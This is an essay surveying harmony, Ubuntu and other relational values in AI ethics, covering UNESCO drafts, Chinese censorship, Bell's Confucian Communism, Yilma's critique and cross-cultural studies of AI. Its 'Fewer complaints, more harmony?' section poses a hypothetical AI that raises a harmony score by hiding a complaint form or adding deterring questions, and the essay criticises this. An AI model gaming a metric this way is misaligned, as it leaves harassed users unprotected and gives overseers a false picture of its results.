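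In his later slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng still treats giving up "meaningful and sufficient human control" as a red line. He also argues that aligning AI with human values won't be enough, because human values will have to adapt too. A government that accepted both this red line and an AI's claim to continued existence would probably need courts to decide whether to delete an advanced system, and the power to switch it off until they ruled.

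### How UNESCO dropped harmony

Zeng was one of 24 experts who drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. UNESCO (2020) published their first version that May, with "Living in harmony" as one of its values. After a public consultation produced more than 50,000 comments, the group expanded the value in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), whose preamble mentions the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. By the time government experts agreed on UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), the value's name and meaning had changed.

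| Version | Name of the value | What it asks people to seek | What AI should not undermine |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Living in harmony | A future for the common good, without conflict or violence | Safety |
| September 2020 | Living in harmony and peace | "Non-conflictual, peaceful relations, tending towards consensus" | Safety |
| June 2021 | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies | Peaceful relations, tending towards care for others | Freedom, autonomous decision-making and safety |

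The September draft comes close to what Confucians call sameness. A system that followed it might treat a strike or a protest march as a fault to correct, since both involve conflict and neither tends towards consensus. The June version removed "consensus" and "non-conflictual", and protected people's freedom to decide for themselves. It is closer to Confucian harmony than the September draft, although it no longer uses the word "harmony". It isn't clear who wanted the word removed.

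Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, the South African philosopher who chaired the drafting group, connects the value with several traditions. In slides for a 2023 workshop, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, she linked "mutual human bondedness" to Ubuntu, Mahayana Buddhism and Daoism. She wrote that recognizing this bondedness should underpin global AI regulation "precisely to ensure diversity". Her example was privacy, which matters in every culture, though a culture that stresses individual rights may express it differently from one that stresses duties.

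The record of the negotiations mentions only Ubuntu. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the United Kingdom asked for the source of the paragraph that describes every human as part of a greater whole, and the report names Ubuntu as the inspiration. The first version said that the whole "is diminished when others are diminished", which also echoes Desmond Tutu's description of Ubuntu. This is good evidence that Ubuntu shaped the paragraph. Buddhism and Daoism certainly shaped how its leading drafter explains the idea, but that is weaker evidence that they shaped the wording.

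One clause of UNESCO's value, that AI systems should not "divide and turn individuals and groups against each other", could create a duty that fairness would not. For example, a news feed might show each side of a divided town the worst behaviour of the other because anger keeps people reading. This would violate the clause even though the feed treats both sides alike, which would satisfy many tests of fairness, and no single post is dangerous. An auditor could test for this by giving the feed to half of a group of volunteers for a month and then asking everyone in the group how they feel about the other side.

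UNESCO didn't attach a test like this to the value. The text's firmest limits, such as its rejection of social scoring and mass surveillance, come under its proportionality principle, which relies on human rights.

The new name also drew criticism. In 2020 the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD) asked UNESCO to remove subjective terms with no clear international definition, such as "fairness" and "quality of life", so harmony was not the only vague word in the draft. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), GPD objected that nobody had defined "just" societies, and worried that governments would interpret the phrase in ways that conflicted with human rights.

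They are free to do so because the Recommendation isn't binding. The OECD's policy database entry on it, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes its implementation as voluntary. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that several countries outside the rich West have adopted UNESCO's principles, and that Latin American and Caribbean governments aligned with them in the Santiago Declaration. But a government can endorse all the principles without checking whether a news feed sets its citizens against each other.

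### Cooperation in the middle of a race

The Beijing list responds more directly than the national list to the complaint that states treat AI as a race. But its endorsers were universities, research institutes and an industry alliance, which could not commit China's government, let alone a foreign one. Its clause on the race sets no limit on what anyone may build and gives rivals no way to check on each other. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side still has the same reasons to press ahead.

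In his 2021 article, Zeng presented harmony, inclusion and openness as China's policy for international cooperation on AI. He also described the Chinese government's plan to make the country a premier AI innovation centre by 2030. He saw no contradiction between the two because he expected the world to have several such centres. He favoured what he called virtuous competition, in which researchers try to beat each other on shared tests and publish their code so that others can find its flaws.

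This describes much of science fairly well, and such competition can benefit everybody. The description is less accurate where a lead brings military or commercial power. Zeng acknowledged that countries generally regard models and algorithms as strategic high ground, but replied that sharing is still the fastest route to innovation. That may be true, but a government that fears falling behind may accept slower progress for everyone rather than help its rival advance faster.

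Competition also continued inside China after the national committee put harmony first. In his slides from 2020, a year later, Zeng described food-delivery riders trapped by route-planning software. If some riders delivered faster, the system required the same of the rest and fined those who were late. Riders risked their lives by breaking traffic rules to keep up, in a win-lose contest with each other. The slides also link to a news report that the delivery companies Ele.me and Meituan hurried to improve conditions after public criticism.

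Zeng's article also describes how some Chinese schools and universities installed cameras that read pupils' facial expressions, which invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with teachers. Education departments and members of the public objected, and the schools suspended the system. In both cases, people made life with AI more harmonious by complaining about it in public.

### "To be harmonised"

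The Chinese government has cited harmony as one reason for restricting public complaints. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004. As China Media Project recounts, internet censorship remained key to keeping the regime stable, and people online soon began saying that a deleted post had "been harmonised" (*bei hexie*). *Bei* marks the passive in Chinese, so in this joke harmony is something the authorities do to people rather than something people create together.

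*Hexie* with different characters and a change of tone means "river crab", so the crab became a code word for censorship. The word was apt because "crab" was already slang for a bully, as China Digital Times' *River crab* explains. *Harmony as Language Policy in China* (2016) describes official harmony as a way of justifying and enforcing stability and order, and connects it with a policy that favours a single standard language. Harmony in this sense is closer to uniformity than to a blend of differences.

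This history matters for AI because software can now do the censoring. Suppose a city uses an AI system to moderate a residents' forum, and residents post 100 angry messages about contaminated tap water, 20 of which contain threats. Deleting those 20 would make the forum safer, but a system that measures harmony by the absence of anger would delete all 100. The forum would be calmer, but people would still be drinking the water. The national committee's first principle includes both "societal security" and human rights, but doesn't specify which takes priority if officials think they conflict.

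Confucians can reply that this is not harmony. According to the *Analects*, in Di Toro's translation, a noble person "is in harmony but does not conform". The same idea appears in Zeng's slides as "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" Di Toro also cites the philosopher JeeLoo Liu, who thinks the Confucian idea would let designers preserve human ethical diversity in machines.

The reply is right about the classical texts, but even supporters of harmony can easily confuse it with conformity. Zeng's slides list Japanese *wa* as a related ideal and define it as "peaceful unity and conformity", although the noble person avoids conformity. Restoring a deleted post also takes more than a correct interpretation of Confucius, because somebody must have the power to overrule the official who had it deleted.

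The city could at least tell people when it removes a post from the residents' forum and record the reason. Residents would also need the right to appeal to a body the city doesn't control. An engineer who revealed that officials had ordered the system to hide complaints about the water would need protection from dismissal or arrest.

Some existing documents include ways to challenge decisions and hold people accountable. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* points out that the EU guidelines require AI systems to be transparent and explicable so that people can contest their decisions. UNESCO's text calls for an effective remedy against discrimination and biased decisions by algorithms. During the UNESCO negotiations, governments agreed to keep a reference to protecting whistle-blowers, although Russia and Iran said their laws did not distinguish whistle-blowers from other people. China's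 national list includes people's right to know and choose how others use their personal data, and calls for ways to hold developers and users accountable.

None of these protections depends on the idea of harmony, but a Confucian has good reason to support them. They would help a modern official or engineer object as Yan Ying's good minister does, and an independent court could also overrule the ruler, which the minister can't do.

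### Bell's Confucian Communism

In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Daniel Bell (2026) defends a wider role for Chinese political ideas in AI design. He describes China's mainstream political culture as Confucian Communism. The state is officially Marxist but increasingly seeks legitimacy from Confucian values. Bell argues that both traditions aim to free people from material necessity and offer complementary ideas of what people should do next. Confucians see the good life as humane and harmonious relationships, starting with the family, while communists see it as creative work, with machines doing the labour that society needs.

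He applies this to three products. Self-driving cars would give people time to talk with loved ones, which Confucians value, or to write and paint, which communists value. Designers might make robot caregivers ugly so that nobody becomes attached to them, which would avoid the problem, raised in *Just Hierarchy*, of cute robots replacing family care. He considers AI teachers a second choice for places without enough human ones, because a good teacher also sets an example and builds affection through rituals such as eating, drinking and singing with students after class.

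The ugly robot is the best example here of a design requirement that comes from harmony and probably wouldn't come from fairness or safety. Engineers could test it by comparing how often families visit when the robot is ugly and when it is cute. But the requirement is worse for people whose lives don't fit the Confucian pattern. A widow without children or nearby friends, for example, would get an ugly robot even though she has no family visits to protect.

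Bell's two traditions can also disagree. If a robot gives a man a free evening, the communist would be happy for him to spend it composing music alone, while the Confucian would prefer him to visit his mother. Bell doesn't say which should prevail. A designer might leave the choice to the man, but would then be relying on a third value, personal freedom.

Censorship poses a more serious difficulty. According to China Digital Times, critics of Hu's harmonious society argued that the government had created a surface appearance of harmony by suppressing whatever the Communist Party disliked. Bell's examples concern cars, homes and classrooms, and his essay doesn't discuss censorship, but an AI teacher would soon encounter it. Suppose a student asks about a protest that the government has removed from the internet. An honest answer would earn the student's trust and support her intellectual development,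 both of which Bell's Confucian teacher values, but it might also break the law. Bell doesn't explain in the essay how a designer should handle that conflict.

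## Are these ideas too vague to build with?

China's national committee put harmony first on its list of AI principles without saying how to test for it. Critics suspect that many non-Western ideas proposed for AI are similarly vague, and that people endorse them easily because they give no practical guidance. The strongest published version of this criticism is about Ubuntu. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Kinfe Yilma (2025) argues that Ubuntu's principles are unclear, that developers could not apply them to AI, and that they don't represent a continent of 55 countries.

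### Yilma's case against Ubuntu

Writers who list Ubuntu's principles tend to include solidarity, hospitality, consensus and the like. Yilma finds these too generic, and sees little evidence that solidarity and consensus are specifically African. The most official list comes from a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. It lists Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as separate values, although Ubuntu is itself communitarian. It also includes freedom from domination and discrimination, which human rights law protects everywhere.

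Yilma also doesn't see how a developer could turn the saying "a person is a person through others" into a design. He accepts that engineers can design for a value, but only if they know what it requires. People have used the word "Ubuntu" for an ideology, an ethic, an approach to reconciliation and a way of doing business, and the saying became the popular explanation of it only in the early 1990s.

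Metz's instructions for cars and robots partly answer this objection, but they come from his own theory, which other philosophers dispute. A developer who wanted to build a system based on Ubuntu ethics would first have to choose whose version to use.

Metz uses "African" to mean sub-Saharan, which leaves out about a dozen members of the African Union. Even in South Africa, Ubuntu appears in the interim constitution of 1993 but not in the final one. Yilma adds that attacks on migrants from other African countries suggest that Ubuntu's ideals are not mainstream there.

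*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) partly answers the charge of vagueness by noting that many African languages have a word, such as *ubuntu*, *botho* or *obuntu-bulamu*, for people's dependence on one another and the conduct they owe each other. This suggests that the concern is widespread, but not that people agree on what it requires. The paper's list of shared values includes both harmony and conformity, which Confucians carefully distinguish.

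Whether Ubuntu represents all of Africa matters least to a builder, because a clinic in Durban can design for Ubuntu without Egypt's agreement. The attacks on migrants show that people fall short of Ubuntu, as they do of human rights, but they don't show that the idea is unclear. Yilma's doubt about turning Ubuntu into a design is much harder to dismiss.

### What African governments wrote

Yilma then read the national AI strategies of the five African countries that had published one in English, to see whether governments themselves had spelled out an African ethics of AI. Mauritius's strategy (2018) called for a code of ethics without specifying what it should contain. Egypt's strategy (2019) had no ethical framework, and the charter that followed in 2023 lists five principles much like those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ghana planned to circulate the OECD and UNESCO guidelines,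 while Rwanda promised practical guidelines of its own.

Only Benin's strategy (2023) reflects Ubuntu, and only indirectly. It never uses the word, but it calls for AI systems designed with regard for "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity, among other things. Even this may overstate the connection, because the drafters could have taken the first four terms from the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, where they are four of the five headings.

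The continental documents were no more specific. A 2021 blueprint for national strategies doesn't mention Ubuntu, though South Africa led its development. A 2024 white paper from the African Union's development agency called for a definition of African AI ethics, but also told governments to adopt UNESCO's Recommendation. The African Union's own strategy, from July 2024, says that future guidelines should "respect" values such as Ubuntu. Yilma points out that "respect" could mean building on Ubuntu or merely not damaging it. He asks policymakers and scholars to define African AI ethics and say how its principles apply.

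These omissions are weak evidence that Ubuntu is too vague. Digital ministries led most of the drafting, and Yilma thinks teams with ethicists would have paid more attention to ethics. Officials who started from the OECD's principles may never have considered Ubuntu.

Newer documents mention Ubuntu more readily. By April 2026, the OECD listed adopted AI strategies in about 17 African countries. According to the OECD's summary, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026), Zimbabwe wants to shape AI in line with Ubuntu, but the ethical commitments listed are familiar: dignity, privacy, transparency, inclusivity, safety and accountability. iAfrica reports that a planned framework would require AI systems to promote social cohesion, shared humanity and collective well-being. These requirements are more distinctive but no easier to check. African Law Matters' *Strategy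 Without Statute* praises the Ubuntu framing as "genuinely African and not derivative", but, as its title indicates, Zimbabwe still lacks a statute.

South Africa came closest to making Ubuntu official policy. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) calls Ubuntu "a beacon and a lens". However, its six principles of responsible AI do not depend on its paragraph about Ubuntu. They are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability, the same six that Microsoft uses.

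The minister withdrew the draft that same month because its reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). A new version is due before the cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). The withdrawal had nothing to do with Ubuntu, but the drafters now have a second chance to specify what Ubuntu requires.

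### When Ubuntu changes the answer

The University of Cape Town essay criticises academic writers for using Ubuntu as a buzzword, but it also finds exceptions, especially on privacy and consent. Suppose a man sends his DNA to a company that uses AI to predict disease. His results also reveal something about his sister's risk, so on a relational view the company has obligations to her as well, whereas on the usual view his consent is enough. Some authors propose that people should govern such data together, as a commons. This would change who has a say, although the essay notes that feminist ethics supports the same conclusion.

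It also praises Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), who use African feminist ethics to rework Ubuntu. They warn that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu can keep women marginalized. They also argue that debates about sustainable AI ignore the women farmers and carers displaced or harmed by mines and electronic waste sites. They see a failure of solidarity, as well as a gap in the law, when companies put such sites in Africa because regulation is weak.

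This makes Ubuntu more specific by identifying people whose losses a general appeal to community could hide. But a regulator would still need to know who owes what to whom, and the essay finds the account "light on procedural detail".

### Is fairness any clearer?

Defenders of these traditions can reply that Western principles are vague too. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) argues that AI principles in general are meaningless because people disagree about what words such as "privacy" and "fairness" mean. Even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. Munn also calls the principles isolated, because developers study and work in places that largely ignore ethics, and toothless, because there is no penalty for breaking them.

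Munn cites an experiment in which telling developers to consider their profession's code of ethics had no discernible effect on their decisions. In interviews at five companies, everyone agreed that ethics was important, but nobody said their AI development took it into account. He would prefer broader work on injustice and narrower work on measurable things such as accuracy.

*In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) replies that Munn picked bad examples and expected too much. Lundgren considers a requirement operational if a non-ethicist can tell whether a developer has met it, even if it doesn't explain how to build the product. The guidelines he cites most, which he helped write, turn seven broad principles into more than 70 requirements. One requires developers to balance accuracy against explainability depending on the use, with accuracy often mattering more in healthcare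 and explainability more in policing.

Lundgren also argues that a broad word can be useful because it is broad. Suppose an AI system screens two groups of 100 people for a disease. In the first group 50 people are ill, and in the second 10 are. The system flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both groups, but a flagged person has an 80% chance of being ill in the first group and only a 31% chance in the second. With illness rates this different, a system that misses some ill people and flags some healthy ones can't equalise both its error rates and the chance that a flagged person is ill. "Fairness" covers both aims, and Lundgren would make developers choose one and tell people which they chose.

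Harmony could work in the same way, as a broad aim that requires developers to choose and disclose a more exact rule. Fairness has a large advantage, though, because statisticians have worked out several exact measures of it and shown how they conflict. A developer who wanted a harmonious system would have to borrow a rule from elsewhere, such as Nash's product of gains. So the reply to Yilma succeeds only in part, because both kinds of value start out vague but people have done much more work on fairness.

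Lundgren's standard can also be harder to meet than he suggests. One of his examples requires companies to describe their systems in a "clear, understandable, and proactive manner". He thinks a reasonable person can tell whether a company has done this, but two inspectors could easily disagree.

Even detailed rules don't prevent disagreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three AI models judge 5,000 answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document on how the company's models should behave. One judge found problems in 48.1% of the answers, and the others in 35.5% and 36.5%. Most disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles, not from oversights.

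The judges' agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. For two judges,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A low kappa can be misleading when nearly every answer is acceptable. For example, if two judges each reject 5 answers out of 100, but never the same ones, they agree on 90% of the answers. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is about −0.05. *SpecEval* (2025), which compared human and AI judges on the same OpenAI document, attributes its own low kappas to this effect. The explanation doesn't fit the 5,000 answers, because every judge rejected more than a third of them. It would therefore be unfair to expect perfect agreement about tact when people can't reach it even with a long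 rulebook.

### Four tests

Lundgren's standard is a good start, but developers need more from a value than a way to check compliance. The value should make clear what counts as failure and give developers a way to rank options, because a system often has several acceptable ones. Independent judges should mostly agree when they apply it. It should also be hard to game, so that a system can't score well without serving the value's purpose.

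| Value | Defines failure? | Ranks options? | Would judges agree? | Resists gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tact | In clear cases | Case by case | Uncertain | Poorly: flattery can pass for tact |
| Confucian improvement | Yes | No, only pass or fail | Yes, once they agree on a baseline | Poorly: a designer can choose a convenient baseline |
| Metz's constraints | In clear cases | No, needs weights as well | Less often where risk is involved | Fairly well, if the system can't redefine harm |
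| Set points | Yes | Yes, by distance from the target | Yes, once they agree on targets | Only as well as the measurements do |
| Contemplative prompts | No | No | Uncertain | Poorly: wise-sounding prose can score well |

The entries on agreement are predictions, but they would be easy to check. For tact, researchers could give 20 nurses the same 50 transcripts and ask which replies were tactful.

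A "no" in the table isn't always a serious defect. Metz's constraints don't need to rank options if a designer combines them with a rule that does. Set points do best overall, but mainly because someone has already made the difficult decision of what the targets should be.

Doing well on the first three tests isn't enough either. A hospital's average patient rating defines failure, ranks every reply and gives every auditor the same number, but it would reward an assistant for cheerfully misleading a woman with terminal cancer.

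### Fewer complaints, more harmony?

Suppose a social platform with 10,000 users tells its AI system to increase harmony, and measures harmony as the percentage of users who don't complain in a given month. Each month, 400 users are harassed and half of them complain. The system can recommend hiring moderators, which would reduce the harassment, or moving the complaint form to a page that few people will find.

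| Plan | Users harassed | Users who complain | Harmony score | Share of harassed users who complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 400 | 200 | 98.0% | 50% |
| Hire moderators | 240 | 120 | 98.8% | 50% |
| Hide the form | 400 | 20 | 99.8% | 5% |

Hiding the form gives the best score and does nothing about the harassment. The system could learn a similar trick without anyone intending it, such as having a chatbot ask people ten questions first because fewer of them then complain.

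The last column reveals the trick, but the platform can't fill it in from complaint records, because those leave out people who gave up. It would need to survey randomly chosen users anonymously, and the survey should also include people who have left. Otherwise, the platform could improve its results by driving away the users who suffer the most harassment.

Safety measures have the same weakness, since a factory can lower its recorded accident rate by discouraging workers from reporting accidents. Measures of harmony are probably more vulnerable, because people easily mistake silence for harmony. A Confucian could treat complaints as a form of remonstrance and judge the platform by how many lead to a remedy. The platform might then encourage complaints about trivial problems that it could fix at once, so an outside auditor would have to read a sample of the complaints.

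### Does writing a value down distort it?

Some writers would object to testing values this way at all. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* argues that trust is a relationship between people, and that nobody can build it into a system and then certify it. A company can publish an explanation that satisfies a regulator but means nothing to the people affected. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may also have good reason to distrust a system that complies with every standard.

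The argument extends to other relational values. People learn respect or tact over years by practising it with particular people, and much of what they know is hard to put into words. A programmer has to decide in advance which features of a situation matter, and sooner or later those features will mislead the system. For example, a care robot with a rule to greet the oldest person in the room first would wake a sleeping grandmother to show her respect. Her family might also greet her less often because they think the robot has already done it.

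This is a strong argument against treating any score as the whole of a value, but a much weaker one against writing anything down. The *Classic of Filial Piety* states a duty to object, the African Charter lists the rights of peoples, and Buddhist monks live by more than 200 rules. People in these traditions apply written rules with judgement, as courts do.

Developers can also train a language model on examples of tactful replies without defining tact. This avoids some of the distortion, but someone still has to choose the examples and check what the model learned. Written rules also protect people with little power. If a hospital's only standard is good judgement, a patient misled by its AI assistant will struggle to prove that the hospital did anything wrong.

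### Standards that a community sets

A community could set standards for one system without defining harmony or Ubuntu for everyone. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* recommends that developers work with communities throughout a system's life and build long-term relationships with them. It also recommends that developers keep a record, which an auditor could check, of whom they consulted and how they encoded those people's values.

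Suppose a rural clinic wants an AI assistant to answer patients' messages. A panel of patients, relatives and nurses reads 60 sample replies and votes privately on whether each is acceptable. If at least 80% agree about a reply, it becomes a test case, and the developers can't release a new version that gets it wrong. Perhaps the panel reaches 80% agreement on 45 replies. The other 15 show where the community is divided, for instance over whether to tell a son about his mother's diagnosis. The assistant would pass messages like those to a nurse.

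This procedure defines failure through examples and measures agreement instead of assuming it. The panel could make gaming harder by keeping some cases secret from the developers and replacing them every year. The procedure wouldn't rank every possible reply, but it would give the developers something definite to work with and leave the judgement to people who know the clinic.

The panel would also avoid Yilma's question about representing a continent, because it would speak only for the people who use the clinic. A company with a billion users could hardly hold a meeting in every town, but it might set a minimum standard for everyone, such as never lying about a diagnosis, and let local panels add to it.

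A panel can easily reproduce the inequalities around it. If older men do most of the talking, they will set the standard, which is why Mensah and van Wynsberghe's criticism matters here. Private votes would help, and so would reserving places for women and for people the clinic has treated badly.

The clinic's panel also needs the power to delay a release. Lundgren points out that many guidelines already ask developers to involve the people affected, but developers can consult them and then change nothing. Munn describes an external council that Google announced in 2019, which would have reviewed the company's AI projects without the power to veto any of them.

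Even a powerful panel could fail a patient whose neighbours all disagree with her. South Africa's withdrawn draft proposed an AI ombudsperson who would let people challenge AI systems' decisions and obtain redress. The patient could take her case to such an office even if the whole panel had approved the assistant's reply.

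## Do cultures differ in what they want from AI, as these proposals assume?

Many advocates of harmony and reciprocity say that Western ethics is individual and competitive, that other traditions are relational and harmonious, and that AI should reflect the difference. Schmer-Galunder, for example, writes that AI datasets represent a person as a bounded, autonomous self and a community as a mere collection of such selves, while most human societies have understood persons through their relationships.

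Some people use this contrast to argue that AI built for people in China or Nigeria should hold relational values because people there do. Others use it to argue that relational values are right, whoever holds them. Surveys can test what people want, but not which values are right. If 90% of a country's people wanted a chatbot that flattered them, that wouldn't make flattery good for them. Proposals to build a different AI for each culture therefore need survey evidence, but no opinion poll could refute Metz, who argues only that relational values are right.

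### What people say they want

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, tested the contrast directly with 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese adults. They started from a distinction in cultural psychology between people who see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings (an independent view of the self) and people who see themselves as connected to others and adjust to their surroundings (an interdependent view).

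Each participant read about one imagined AI, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered species. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected with it. They then made nine choices between an AI with less capacity to influence people (scored 1) and one with more (scored 2), such as an AI without emotions and one with them.

| Average answer | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation explained by group |
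|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| AI's capacity to influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The last column gives the effect size, η², the share of variation in answers that is associated with group membership. Culture mattered a good deal for how active people wanted AI to be, but much less for control. Even the Chinese average for control was well above the middle of the scale.

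On individual questions, Chinese respondents differed from European Americans, but not always in the direction that Confucian writers on AI recommend. An AI that behaves differently in different situations appealed to 89% of the Chinese respondents and 33% of the European Americans, which sounds like support for tact. But 66% of the Chinese respondents wanted AI to keep up a personal connection with people, whereas Bell suggests making care robots ugly so that people don't get attached to them. Another 52% preferred AI that interacts with people on its own terms, although Bell and Wang want AI to rank below humans.

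Ge and colleagues used new measures and fairly small samples. The Chinese group was younger, 70% male and better off by its country's standards, but the two groups' answers still differed after adjustment for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The Chinese participants answered in Chinese and the Americans in English, so translation may explain some of the difference.

In a later study, *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, which PsyPost reported on, Folk, Wu and Heine asked 675 university students to imagine talking with a chatbot. Students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy it more than those with a European background did, and were less uncomfortable with other people bonding with a chatbot. The team found similar differences among 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. These findings make the result on connection from the survey by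 Ge and colleagues more credible, but they don't replicate that survey, because the study asked about companionship and not about control.

The contrast is weaker when people describe what they want in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted 1,500 people's instructions for an ideal language model using a list of values that psychologists have used across cultures. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of people. Nobody asked for inner harmony, the return of favours or a sense of belonging, and only one person mentioned honouring elders.

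This survey is weaker evidence against harmony than it looks. The respondents were all English-speaking online workers, few came from poorer countries, and they wrote only about 40 words each. "Inner harmony" also means peace of mind, which is different from the harmony Yan Ying compared to soup. 22% of respondents asked for politeness, which a Confucian might count as part of harmony.

The regional differences are more informative because they don't match a divide between an individualist West and a relational rest of the world. Respondents from the Nordic countries were 19 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to want a model they could customise. Those from German-speaking Europe were 21 points more likely to want caution, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran these comparisons to generate hypotheses and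 weren't sure how to explain most of the differences.

Wealth may explain some differences that look cultural. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to question 80,508 users of the company's model Claude in 159 countries. People in rich Western countries more often wanted help managing a complicated life, while people in Africa, South Asia and Latin America more often wanted help starting a business, which makes sense where investors are scarce. Worries about human autonomy ranked near the top in almost every region, including those whose traditions are said to put the individual second.

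East Asian users were the most likely to want AI to help them become financially independent (15%, against 10% overall). Anthropic noticed that they often connected this wish, which sounds individualist, with duties to their families. One Korean user, for example, wanted money to support their parents in retirement. Counting how many users had the wish would not have revealed the Confucian reason for it. However, Anthropic found this connection by reading quotations, and everyone interviewed had already chosen to use Claude.

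### Who takes advantage of a machine?

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) studied how people behave rather than what they say in surveys. They had 600 people in Japan play games for money and compared them with 604 people who had played the same games in the United States. Each person played once, with either a human or an AI agent.

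Some participants played the prisoner's dilemma, and others played a trust game. In the trust game, the first player can stop at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

American participants cooperated significantly less with AI agents than with humans. Japanese participants cooperated equally with both, although the researchers had predicted that the Japanese would also take advantage of machines. Americans felt bad about exploiting a human but not a machine, while the Japanese reacted the same way to exploiting either.

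So the two countries do differ in whether people treat a machine as a partner, but Americans are no more competitive with one another than the Japanese are. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little or no difference in how much Japanese and American people cooperate with others, and a survey of 1,506 studies that found little variation in cooperation across 70 societies. In some games, Americans have been more trusting of strangers than the Japanese. These findings are the best evidence here against the idea that Western people are competitive and others harmonious.

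That could matter for design, because Bell and Wang want self-driving cars to give way by default. If people drive the way they played the games, human drivers in Ohio would push in front of such cars more often than drivers in Osaka. But one-off online games are weak evidence of how people behave in traffic, and the Japanese data date from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

### Does a chatbot change culture with its language?

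Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same psychological tests in English and Chinese. Both models' answers were more interdependent and more sensitive to context in Chinese. Developers may therefore have less reason to add relational values for people who use these models in Chinese.

MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes tests in which models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pairs of circles that overlapped more or less, to represent closeness to family or colleagues. The researchers also asked GPT to choose between two insurance slogans. In English it leaned towards "Your future, your peace of mind", and in Chinese towards one about "your family's future". Telling the models in English to play a Chinese person also moved their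 answers towards Chinese patterns.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to repeat the work with eight models and more questions. They concluded that the prompt's language had minimal effect. It had no effect on logic puzzles in any model, and no model showed a consistent tendency across tasks. They suspect that the original result came from the particular models and tasks used. Some of those tasks had as few as four questions.

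Sun and Wang's results are a little less negative than that conclusion. They tested eight models in four main experiments, and language made a significant difference in seven of the 32 comparisons, when chance alone would produce one or two. GPT and all four Chinese models showed an effect in at least one experiment, while Claude, Gemini and Grok showed none. The study also wasn't an exact replication, because the original questions weren't public. Sun and Wang made the models give reasons, and in one experiment had them answer as an average Chinese person, which could easily hide a difference between languages. Language seems to shift a model's answers sometimes, but too inconsistently for a developer to rely on.

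Newer work finds that models can answer similarly in English and Chinese even where speakers of the two languages differ. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how people and models interpret words such as "this" and "that" from their own position or someone else's. In one condition that required taking another person's view, 86% of Chinese speakers chose the same answer, compared with 62.5% of English speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed with the language. Across four conditions, the rate at which it chose a given pair of answers differed by at most six percentage points between English and Chinese. The models' answers were closer to the English speakers' pattern. The study tested perspective in language, however, so it provides little evidence about ethics.

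When a model's answer changes with the language, culture may not be the reason. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and that a study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and can influence models' answers about China. A model trained on text from a censored internet learns from what officials allowed people to publish. If a developer treated its Chinese answers as a record of Chinese values, the model might recommend deleting complaints about the water to preserve harmony.

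Developers can also specify the user's culture in the prompt, a method that *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) calls cultural prompting. This is easy, but a model told to answer as "a Chinese person" has to rely on some picture of the average Chinese person. A user who doesn't fit that picture may get worse advice than she would have without the prompt.

### Rivals inside every tradition

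The historical objection is that the contrast compares the philosophy of one culture with the commercial practice of another. Jiyuan Yu pointed out that harmony was also a Greek ideal. Aristotle gave two of the ten books of his *Nicomachean Ethics* to friendship. In the 1980s, the American writers Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed an ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another.

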